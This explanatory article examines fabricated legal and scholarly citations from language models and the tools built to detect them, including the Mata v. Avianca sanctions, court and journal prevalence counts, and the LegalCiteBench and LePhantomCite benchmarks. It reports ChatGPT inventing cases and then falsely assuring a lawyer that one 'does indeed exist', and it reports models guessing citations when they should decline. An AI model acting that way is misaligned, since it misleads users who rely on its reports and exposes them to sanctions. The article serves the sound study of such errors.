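# Detecting fabricated citations and legal authorities from language models, by direct prompting and by agents that search

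## What fabricated citations are and how a checker is scored

A fabricated citation refers to a court case, research paper or web page that does not exist, or combines details of different real works. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce such citations when a user asks for sources, and many writers call them hallucinated citations. False references existed before chatbots, but since 2023 they have appeared in court filings and scientific papers often enough to worry judges and editors. Researchers have responded with software that tries to catch them. Much of this software also uses LLMs, which assess a citation either from their training alone or by looking it up.

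The problem became widely known through Mata v. Avianca, a suit in federal court in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air transport. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers filed an opposition that cited a series of decisions, several of them for the point that a bankruptcy suspends the deadline. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who wrote it, had found little through his firm's research service, whose subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine, and typed requests such as "show me more cases".

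Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not locate most of the decisions. The court could not either, and it ordered copies. Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the papers, handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and they did not admit where the cases came from until late May. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) found that six of the decisions did not exist. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research, but he punished the lawyers for bad faith because they had kept standing by the cases after their opponent and the court questioned them. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion.

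### The parts of a citation

The invented decisions looked real partly because each had a complete and correctly formed citation. US lawyers follow the Bluebook, a manual that sets the order of a citation's parts. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton University study by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), explains the format with the example Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993).

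The case name identifies the parties. The reporter citation after it shows where to find the decision, which begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter, second series. The second page number, 767, is the pinpoint page, which lawyers call a pincite, where a reader should find the quotation or claim. The parentheses contain the court, here the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, and the year.

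References to research papers have a similar structure. Many also include a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to the publisher's page for the paper. The table shows Aves v. Shah next to the reference for an audit of the medical literature that Topaz and colleagues published in The Lancet in 2026.

| Part | Court case | Research paper | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or title | Aves v. Shah | "Fabricated citations" | No such work exists, or the name belongs to a work at another address |
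| Authors | None in the citation | Topaz, Roguin, Gupta, Zhang and Peltonen | Real researchers who did not write the paper, or invented ones |
| Address | 997 F.2d 762 | The Lancet, volume 407, issue 10541, pages 1779–1781 | Nothing is there, or a different work is |
| Pinpoint page | 767 | Usually absent | The page does not contain the quotation or support the claim |
| Court and year, or year alone | 10th Cir. 1993 | 2026 | Another court decided the case, or the year is wrong |
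| Identifier | None here | 10.1016/S0140-6736(26)00603-3 | The DOI leads nowhere, or to another paper |

Many of the false citations in Mata used the numbers of other, real cases. ChatGPT cited the invented Petersen v. Iran Air as 905 F. Supp. 2d 121, where United States v. ISS Marine Services begins, and added a Lexis number that belongs to another case. A checker that only tests whether some decision begins at that page would accept the citation, so a checker must also test whether the case name matches.

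Some fabricated citations are partly correct. Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, another of the six, cited Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines at 516 F.3d 1237 and In re BDC 56 LLC at 330 B.R. 466, among other decisions. Real cases with those names exist, but at 516 U.S. 217 and 330 F.3d 111, so the volume numbers are right and the series and pages are wrong. Someone who searched for either name alone would find a real case and might not check further.

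### Fabrication and misrepresentation

Misrepresentation means citing a real source for a claim it does not support, even if every part of the citation is correct. The "Varghese" opinion cited Begier v. I.R.S. under its correct name and address when discussing how bankruptcy pauses other lawsuits, but Castel noted that Begier does not discuss that subject. The lawyers' own filing had the same problem. Only one of the real authorities in it fully supported the point they cited it for, and a second supported its point in part.

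A checker can often catch a fabrication with an index of names and addresses, but to catch a misrepresentation it needs the text of the decision and has to judge what the decision held. Catching a misquotation also requires the text, but a search can settle it without much legal judgment. Liu and colleagues use a finer scheme of five error types in their tests, ranging from nonexistent cases to misstated holdings.

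A human typing error can look the same as a citation invented by a model. In one brief from before the chatbot era, Liu and colleagues found 216 F.3d 659 where the author meant 276 F.3d 659. In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) call a citation "referentially valid" if it effectively refers to some existing authority, and "propositionally valid" if it describes that authority defensibly. A citation with a wrong digit may still be referentially valid, because a reader can work out which case the author meant. They also argue that AI fabrications and other citation errors do not differ in form, and that courts should not treat them differently according to their origin. A checker can therefore establish that a citation is bad, but seldom whether a person or a model introduced the error.

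### Why language models produce plausible citations

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) explains that a language model is in essence a probability distribution over tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. It generates a response by choosing likely continuations of the text so far. After the words "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", a likely continuation is a volume number, then "F.3d", then a page, then a court and year in parentheses, because many citations in the training text follow that format. But the page on which a particular case begins may appear in that text only a few times or never. If the model has not retained the page number, it still produces digits that are more probable than others, and the guessed number looks the same in the output as a recalled one.

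Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, summarizes an argument by Kalai and colleagues that the usual ways of training and grading models reward guessing. If a test gives a point for each right answer and nothing for "I don't know", a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits uncertainty. The user's request can also encourage fabrication. Schwartz asked for cases that supported his argument, so a response that fit his request would contain cases, whether or not any existed. Dahl and colleagues asked four models specific questions about randomly chosen federal cases and recorded false answers from 58% of the time for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. Both models are now long out of date, so those rates are a poor guide to how current models perform.

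### How common they are in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains the public tracker that most figures on court filings come from. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on content an AI system made up, and some in which AI use was only alleged. It therefore misses any fake citation that nobody noticed or that the judge did not comment on.

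It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 the figure was 1,398. Demir gives 2,203 court matters for October, 1,264 of them from 2026, and the newest count, from November 23, is 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In 933 of the 2,203 matters, or about 42%, someone had misrepresented a real authority by citing it for a proposition it does not support. Coverage is best for the United States. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

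The quarterly numbers are more informative than the total, which can only rise, and they fell during 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and thinks the number of cases is modest, all things considered. Liu and colleagues, who identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, had described steady growth and a problem that was not correcting itself. The quarterly counts don't fit that description well, though some of the fall may be due to delays in recording cases. The October version of the tracker held 939 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than it had listed at the end of 2025. Older cases are evidently still being added, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

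Sobel, Liu and Park examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025, whether or not a judge had flagged them, and detected no spike in invalid case citations. Roughly 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before generative AI came into wide use. This finding is compatible with the tracker, because a couple of thousand filings with fake cases would hardly change a rate computed over millions. Human error on that scale could also hide a fair number of fabrications that no court has caught.

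### How common they are in science

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares two large studies of research papers. In the first, the Lancet audit, Topaz and colleagues collected about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, with 125.6 million references. They checked the 97.1 million references that had a DOI or an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical literature. They looked up each identifier and compared its record with the reference as cited. If the two disagreed, they searched scholarly databases for the cited title. They counted a reference as fabricated only if it failed both tests, and they used automated filters, a language model and human review to remove false alarms.

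The study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to about one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

Zhao and colleagues covered a similar number of papers, with 111 million references, from four collections: the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv, the repository SSRN, and the archive PubMed Central, which Topaz and colleagues also used. They matched titles against databases and ignored identifiers. Some real references fail to match because the software misreads the title or no database lists the work. They therefore took the failure rate from before language models as normal and treated the excess as an estimate of fabrication. For 2025, they estimated 146,932 fabricated references, or 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

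The results are much further apart than they look, because the Lancet figures are rates per paper. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million it checked, or about one in 24,000, whereas Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is about one in 370. Part of the gap exists because the audit's average includes 2023, when fabrications were rare. The rest probably reflects differences in method. The audit left out some 28 million references without an identifier, and a reference that a model invented may well lack one. Its double test is also strict, so its rate is roughly a lower bound. The excess-failure method counts fakes of every kind, but it would also count failures caused by any other change since 2023 that made titles harder to match.

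Both studies show an increase, but neither proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues name paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate manipulation as other possible causes.

### An experiment on how often models fabricate cases

Counts of bad citations in filings and papers depend on who uses AI and how carefully they check the output. To test the models themselves, Liu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They collected court filings that contained AI fabrications and reconstructed prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection, with relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation that the court refuse to waive a plaintiff's filing fees, and it includes details of her finances. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from the first GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each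 had been the default for free users, so people without a lawyer were likely to have used these models.

The models produced over 8,000 case citations. Liu and colleagues checked all of them in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as fabricated if it matched no real case, or if the case name did not match the reporter citation. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" as 995 F.2d 348, which is the citation for Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

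Early GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, which is more than five times the GPT-4o rate. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.001).

Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had themselves been cited more than 500 times, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. An obscure precedent may suit an argument better than a famous one, but it is harder to check, so verification can take more work even as the fabrication rate falls.

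Under this definition, the experiment counts a real case as correct even if the citation uses it for something it never held, misquotes it or gives the wrong pinpoint page. The percentages are therefore lower bounds on bad citations of all kinds. They also stop at late 2025, so the experiment cannot confirm or refute Charlotin's explanation for the falling court numbers, which rests partly on newer models.

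### Direct prompting, agentic checking and the harness

After the court began asking questions, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. This was direct prompting, the simplest method of checking, in which a model gives a verdict in one call without search tools. The method is fast and inexpensive, and it can work when the model has retained a good deal about the cited source. But the verdict comes from the same stored patterns that made the fake look plausible.

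In agentic checking, a model searches databases or the web over several steps before it gives a verdict. For Varghese, it might first look up 925 F.3d 1339 and find J.D. v. Azar, a case from a different court. It could then search for "Varghese" among the decisions of the Eleventh Circuit, which supposedly issued the opinion, find nothing, and conclude that the citation is fabricated.

A model cannot run a search by itself. It writes a request, and other software, called the harness, carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The harness also supplies the tools, the memory of earlier steps, the instructions, and a step limit. Two systems with the same model but different harnesses can reach different verdicts, for instance because one runs out of steps before opening the cited decision.

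An empty search result is also ambiguous. The work may not exist, or it may be real but missing from the database, which is called a coverage gap. Schwartz had looked for Varghese and failed to find it. "Maybe it's unpublished," he remembered thinking. "Maybe it was appealed." Varghese was fabricated, but these explanations would have been correct for many real decisions.

### Scoring a checker

Suppose a brief contains 100 citations, of which 10 are bad and 90 are good. The share of bad citations, here 10%, is the base rate. A checker goes through the brief and flags 17 citations:

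| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good citations | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of bad citations that the checker flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. Some papers call it the detection rate. Precision is the share of flagged citations that are bad, 8 of 17, or 47%. The false-positive rate is the share of good citations that the checker wrongly flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse. This checker clears nine out of ten good citations, but more than half of the citations it flags are good, because good citations far outnumber bad ones. Precision falls further as bad citations become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

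Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be a poor measure here. This checker scores 89%, but one that never flagged anything would score 90%.

The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score in the example is 59%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a checker cannot get a high F1 score by doing well on only one. A checker that flagged all 100 citations would have 100% recall and 10% precision. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but the F1 score is 18%.

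F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a user may care more about recall, since a missed fabrication can lead to sanctions while a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary lookup. Studies also count different units. Liu and colleagues, for instance, score flagged passages instead of whole citations, and they count a match if the flagged passage contains the altered one or lies within it.

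A checker may also abstain, with a verdict such as "uncertain" or "none of these", so researchers must decide how to count abstentions. If the checker in the example had answered "uncertain" on the two bad citations it passed and on ten of the good ones, counting abstentions as passes would leave the table unchanged. Counting them as flags would raise recall from 80% to 100% and the false-positive rate from 10% to 21%.

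## LegalCiteBench: what models know about case citations without looking them up

When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, it wrongly answered yes. A yes-or-no question about a realistic citation encourages that answer. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues tried a less direct approach in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023, formally published in 2024). They asked a model an open question about a reference, such as who wrote it, several times in separate sessions. If the model learned the reference in training, the answers should agree. If the reference is fabricated, the model has to make up an answer each time, so the answers will probably differ. The idea comes from police interviewing, where detectives question people separately and compare their accounts.

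### Asking the same question several times

Agrawal and colleagues chose 200 computer science topics at random and asked each of six models for five existing works on every topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for each exact title and counted it as fabricated if the search returned no results. Four experts checked 100 of the GPT-4 titles, and each expert's labels matched the search-based labels on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 fabricated 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and the largest Llama 2 model 66.2%.

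The researchers then tested each model on its own titles. For the indirect method, they asked the model three times who wrote each paper, then had the same model estimate how far the lists of names overlapped, from 0 to 100%. In one example, a session attributed "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" to Mark Braverman and three others, while another named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai. The overlap was zero, which suggests fabrication. For the direct method, the researchers asked the model ten times whether the title existed and used the share of yes answers as the score. They tried three wordings of that question.

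They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random real title scores higher than a random fabricated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On GPT-4, the author question scored 0.878, about the same as the best direct question at 0.887. On ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, the author question did better than any direct question. Neither method worked well on GPT-3 and the smaller Llama models. Combining the two methods gave the best result on every model.

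Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a title may suggest an author. GPT-4 made up a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real "Introduction to Operations Research". The opposite error occurs when a model can recognize a real paper but has not retained its authors. Agrawal and colleagues called their methods only partially reliable and impractically expensive, and acknowledged that a publication index would catch more fabrications.

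### Consistency and court cases

Dahl and colleagues tested whether agreement among a model's answers to a legal question is a good sign that the answer is correct. They drew ten answers to each question, took the share that matched the model's most likely answer as its confidence, and compared confidence with accuracy. The average gap was 6 percentage points for Google's PaLM 2, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2, and the models were generally overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four models, but its consistency was a worse guide to accuracy than PaLM 2's.

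For harder questions, such as what a case held, they therefore counted only contradictions. A contradiction means at least one answer is wrong, but the method misses errors that the model repeats consistently, so it gives a lower bound on errors. GPT-4 contradicted itself on only 8% of questions about what happened after a Supreme Court decision, because it usually said the litigation had ended there, even though many of those cases went back to a lower court.

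Dahl and colleagues also asked models directly whether cases existed, using real cases and fakes such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262". GPT-3.5 accepted between 66% and 97% of the fakes, depending on the level of court. GPT-4 accepted at most 7%, but it also denied the existence of 17% to 24% of real cases. Dahl and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards denying that any case exists. That seems too harsh, because GPT-4 rejected fakes far more often than real cases. It would still be inconvenient as a checker. If one citation in ten were fake, and GPT-4 performed as it did on appeals-court cases, about 31% of the citations it rejected would be fake.

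GPT-4 was much worse at producing citations. Given the name of a real case, it gave the correct citation for about 28% of Supreme Court cases, 2% of appeals-court cases and fewer than 1% of district-court cases. For the rest, it answered wrongly or declined to answer.

### How LegalCiteBench works

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested both skills on newer models. They built 23,646 test items from 1,000 recent opinions in the Caselaw Access Project, Harvard's digital collection of US decisions. Three commercial models summarized the opinions and helped write the questions, but the correct answers came from the opinions' own citations and case records. Three reviewers inspected about 2,100 items and passed roughly 90%. The main fault they found was repetitive wording.

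The 21 models ranged from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all date from 2025 or earlier. None could search, and answers were generally limited to 400 tokens. GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested, also graded the answers.

| Task | Items | Lowest and highest score | Best model | Score for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation retrieval | 4,899 | 0.06–6.80 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 |
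| Citation completion | 4,899 | 0.83–6.35 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 |
| Case matching | 1,997 | 34.62–74.00 | GPT-5 mini | Usually 40 |
| Citation error detection | 5,474 | 41.08–75.59 | SaulLM-54B | 20 or 40 |
| Case verification | 6,377 | 67.04–96.07 | Mistral 7B | 20 or 40 |

All scores are out of 100, but they are not comparable across tasks because on three tasks a relevant but wrong answer still earns points, as the last column shows.

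### Producing a citation

In citation retrieval, a model gets a lawyer's question and has to list the authorities that the original opinion cited. One item concerns a passenger in New Jersey whose car the police searched without a warrant after a traffic stop. The reference answer has more than a dozen citations, including Terry v. Ohio, 392 U.S. 1, the Supreme Court's main decision on stopping and frisking suspects. The list is graded by F1 score, and a citation counts as correct if its volume, reporter and page match, even if the case name doesn't.

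Citation completion is the same task, except that the question includes some of the opinion's citations and the model must supply the rest. For example, a question about a New Hampshire drug case lists three of the opinion's citations, including 168 N.H. 269.

No model reached 7 on either task. If an opinion cites 20 authorities and a model lists ten, of which one is correct, precision is 10%, recall is 5% and the F1 score is just under 7, which would match the best average in the benchmark. Size made only a small difference. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 3.82 on retrieval, and the 8-billion version scored 1.47. SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, scored 3.77.

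A real and relevant precedent counts as wrong if the court did not cite it, and a lawyer could often answer such a question with different cases. These scores therefore don't mean that 93% of the citations were fabricated. Chen and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of the unmatched citations into fabricated, malformed, irrelevant and potentially relevant ones, but they don't report how many fell into each category.

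Case matching requires a model to name a case from an anonymized description of its facts. In an example from North Carolina, police had a hospital draw blood from an unconscious driver without a warrant, and the answer is State v. Romano, 369 N.C. 678. The grader gives 5 points for the right case, 4 for a slight variation, 3 for a related case, 2 for a wrong one and 0 for an irrelevant or missing answer. It then converts the points to a scale of 100, so a model that always names a wrong case scores 40.

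Eighteen of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44, so they rarely identified the case. GPT-5 mini is the clear exception at 74. If all its other answers earned the 40 points given for a wrong case, it found the right one about 57% of the time. Yet it scored below 2 on retrieval and completion, so recognizing a dispute evidently requires different knowledge from listing the authorities an opinion cites.

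The matching scores are questionable for two reasons. Models are asked for precedents on similar issues, but the expected answer is the source case itself, so a model that answers the question as written loses points. In addition, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 53, well above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 42. A model that small probably doesn't recognize more cases than Sonnet, so lenient or erratic grading seems a better explanation.

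### Judging a citation

The error detection task gives the model a paragraph of legal analysis with one citation, which may have the wrong volume, page or reporter series. For example, a paragraph on Kentucky law cites Commonwealth v. Smith as 972 S.W.2d 485, when the volume should be 973. If the citation is wrong, the model scores 100 out of 100 for noticing and correcting the error, 40 for noticing it without giving the right correction, and 20 for missing it. If the citation is correct, the model scores 100 for confirming it and 40 for flagging an error.

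The scoring rules for this task make it hard to use the results to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that verification is easier than generation. A model that always claimed an error and never corrected one would score 40, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. A model that never claimed an error would score 60 if correct and altered paragraphs were equally common, but the researchers do not say whether they were. Only SaulLM-54B scored above 60, at 75.59. Legal training may well have helped it, but the combined score does not show its recall and false-positive rate separately.

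In case verification, the model must decide whether a named case supports a legal principle and, if not, name the case that does. One item describes how the Utah Supreme Court, in Estate of Womack, stressed the statutory limits in probate proceedings. The question is whether a lawyer can cite Clayton v. University of Kansas Hospital Authority for that principle. The correct response is to reject Clayton and name Womack.

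Scores were high here, and a small model, Mistral 7B, led with 96. But a model can answer the Utah question by noticing that the two case names differ and copying the first, without remembering anything about either decision. Items that follow this pattern test careful reading more than legal memory. Other benchmarks give direct-prompting scores for legal excerpts (LePhantomCite) and bibliographic entries (HALLMARK).

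### Misleading answers and abstention

Chen and colleagues use the misleading answer rate to measure how often models name a specific citation or case instead of saying they cannot find the right one. The rate is calculated only among responses that score 40 or less on retrieval, completion and matching, so it does not give the share of all a model's answers that mislead.

The rate of misleading answers was above 94% for 20 models and 89% for GPT-5 mini. The label "misleading" is somewhat broad, because an answer that listed three of the ten correct authorities along with seven others would have an F1 score of 30 and count as misleading. The instructions to act as a legal research expert and list the citations directly also encouraged guessing.

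In another experiment on retrieval and completion, Chen and colleagues told three models not to guess if they were uncertain of a citation. The misleading answer rate fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. A different model graded this experiment, so only the changes are meaningful. The instruction made two of the models decline more often, but it could not supply citations they had not retained, and F1 scores stayed near zero for all three.

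### Whether newer models guess less

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models more broadly, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Like the misleading answer rate, its "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions a model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model guessed instead of declining.

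Google's models have improved greatly by this measure. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave Gemini 3 Pro a rate of 88% in November 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

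In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so rates from before and after that change are not strictly comparable. Even so, it published the 4% and the 59% within a month of each other, so we can't assume that a current model will decline to answer when it lacks the information. The test also covers facts in general, and a model that declines to answer an obscure factual question might still fill in a page number after "F.3d".

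## LePhantomCite: direct prompting and agents on the same legal excerpts

The models in LegalCiteBench could not search, so their scores don't show how much a lookup would have helped. Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite to measure that. They gave five models the same legal excerpts, once with a direct prompt and once with search tools, and asked them to list every false passage. With search, all five found more errors but also flagged more correct passages. For two models, the extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

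### Building the benchmark

The researchers needed legal text with errors in known places. They downloaded 323 federal appeals court briefs from CourtListener, dated 2012 to 2021, before language models were likely to have written any of them. They dropped briefs with more than 200 citations, planted errors in most of the others, and split the text into passages of roughly a paragraph. They then sampled 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs. Half of the excerpts contain at least one planted error.

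The errors fall into five types, all of which judges or opposing lawyers have complained about in real cases. The counts cover the whole dataset.

| Error type | Original | Altered version | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 133 S. Ct. 1017 | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 158 |
| Case name mismatch | Cinel v. Connick, 15 F.3d 1338 | Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338 | 189 |
| Wrong pinpoint page | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 | 177 |
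| Misquotation | "falls within those carve-outs" | "resides within those exclusions" | 167 |
| Misrepresentation | "These rules cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge" | "Any private policies cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge under Kansas law" | 416 |

Non-existent citations and name mismatches are both fabrications. In Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive, for example, a lawyer created a name mismatch by citing "Tinch v. Video Industrial Services" with a Westlaw number that belongs to Dolberry v. Jakob. Liu and colleagues use Jakes v. Youngblood as an example of misrepresentation. A lawyer in that case cited Blackwell v. Eskin for a rule on how precisely a plaintiff must identify defamatory words, but Blackwell does not discuss that rule.

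The researchers made non-existent citations by combining an invented reporter name with random volume and page numbers. They made mismatches by replacing either the case name or the reporter citation with one from another real case. They made both kinds of change throughout a brief so that a correct copy elsewhere would not reveal the error. A wrong pinpoint page always lies between the decision's first page and the page cited in the original brief, so it still belongs to the right case.

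The language model Qwen3-32B made the other changes. For misquotations, it swapped one or two words for synonyms without changing the meaning. For misrepresentations, it rewrote the sentence that the citation supports, for instance by moving the burden of proof to the other party or changing how strictly an appeals court reviews a ruling. A senior legal expert among the researchers reviewed 40 of the misrepresentations and agreed with 95% of the labels.

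Misrepresentation was the hardest type to imitate, so Liu and colleagues added 300 examples that models had written on their own. These come from Dahl and colleagues, who had asked four models to state a case's main holding, the legal rule it established. Liu and colleagues took one answer for each of 300 cases, checked it by hand in Westlaw, and found that only 42 were correct. The original study's consistency test had passed 115 of the answers, so at least 73 were consistent but wrong.

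The two parts together contain 1,300 items with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are bad. The model-written holdings account for 258 of the 416 misrepresentations.

### What counts as finding an error

A checker sees only an excerpt and must return the exact text of each passage it considers bad. For one item, the answer key lists two bad passages. The first is a citation to Fletcher v. District of Columbia, 370 F.3d 1223, 1224, which gives the wrong pinpoint page. The second is a sentence saying that members of the US Parole Commission act under the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, where the brief had named the D.C. Revitalization Act.

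Models rarely select exactly the same words as the key, so a flagged passage counts as correct if it contains the listed passage or lies within it. Under this substring rule, a model would get credit for flagging either the full Fletcher citation with the case name or only "370 F.3d 1223". A flag that covers half of the listed passage and continues into the next sentence would not count.

This rule is reasonable, but it ignores why a model flagged a passage. A model that wrongly believed Fletcher did not exist would get the same credit as one that opened the decision and found that the cited page was wrong. The recall figures therefore measure how often a model flags a bad passage, and it may identify the actual error less often.

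The researchers tested the models on 390 of the 1,300 items. The published percentages imply that these items contain 314 errors, 131 of them misrepresentations.

### Direct prompting against agents

Two of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025 release) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, are commercial. The other three, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-27B, are free to download. All five are well behind the best models of late 2026.

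Both settings used the same basic instructions, but an agent could also take up to 30 steps per excerpt to search CourtListener and the web, read decisions and keep a written record of what it had verified. The typical excerpt has two citations and none has more than 17. These are the scores from the October 2026 version of the study, in percent:

| Model | Precision, direct | Precision, agent | Recall, direct | Recall, agent | F1, direct | F1, agent |
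|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.9 | 40.8 | 58.2 | 84.4 | 45.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.9 | 28.9 | 31.5 | 65.0 | 37.4 | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.9 | 21.1 | 30.7 | 55.1 | 20.0 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.3 | 16.9 | 43.5 | 66.9 | 32.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 41.1 | 20.7 | 18.6 |

GPT-5 had the highest F1 score of the five in both settings, although Claude Code, which ran in its own harness, scored higher at 68.8%. Search raised GPT-5's recall by 26 percentage points, so it found about 265 of the 314 errors instead of 183. Its precision rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, which is over four points each way.

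Recall rose for the other four models too, though for Qwen3-8B the gain is within the margins of error. Yet the F1 scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B fell. The reason is easier to see if the F1 formula is written with counts:

F1 = 2 × errors found / (passages flagged + errors present)

The number of errors present is the same in both settings. Search increases the number of errors found, which is in the numerator of the F1 score, and the number of passages flagged, which is in the denominator. The extra flags raise the score only if the percentage of them that are correct is more than half the old score. Gemini's F1 score without search was 32.0%, so more than 16% of its extra flags had to be correct for its score to rise. The next table applies this test to all five models, with counts estimated from the published percentages.

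| Model | Extra errors found | Extra false flags | Extra flags that were correct | Share needed to raise F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82 | about 70 | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77 | about 100 | 44% | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 105 | about 385 | 21% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 | about 630 | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19 | about 300 | 6% | 10% |

With search, Gemini found 73 more errors, nearly as many as GPT-5, but its false flags rose from about 400 to 1,030, or more than eight new false flags for each additional error found. Qwen3-8B added about 16 false flags for each additional error. Qwen3.6-27B only just passed the test. Its false flags more than quadrupled, but it had made few without search, and it found twice as many errors with search.

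Liu and colleagues think weaker models treat a case's absence from CourtListener as evidence that it is fake. That probably explains some of the false flags, but the test set has only 132 distinct real citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find, far too few to account for most of Gemini's false flags. Failed searches inside a decision may have caused others. The agents' instructions include a warning, for example, that a word in square brackets will not appear in the original, so a careless search for a correct quotation can find nothing. Liu and colleagues examined only GPT-5's mistakes in detail, so the causes of Gemini's remain uncertain.

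The falls in F1 are also small, and for both models the margins of error around the two scores overlap. It is therefore safer to say that search did not improve their F1 scores than that it made them worse. Gemini's loss of precision is clearer, because the margins of error for its two precision scores do not overlap.

Someone checking a brief might still prefer Gemini with search, because it missed a third of the errors instead of more than half, but they would have to deal with about 2.6 false flags per excerpt, up from one. The choice is much easier for GPT-5, whose false flags rose only from 0.8 to one per excerpt.

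### Which errors the agents found

The published breakdown by error type covers only the agents, so it can't show which types search helped with most. This is their recall, in percent, with the number of errors in the test set that the percentages imply:

| Error type | Errors | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 31 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.9 | 58.1 |
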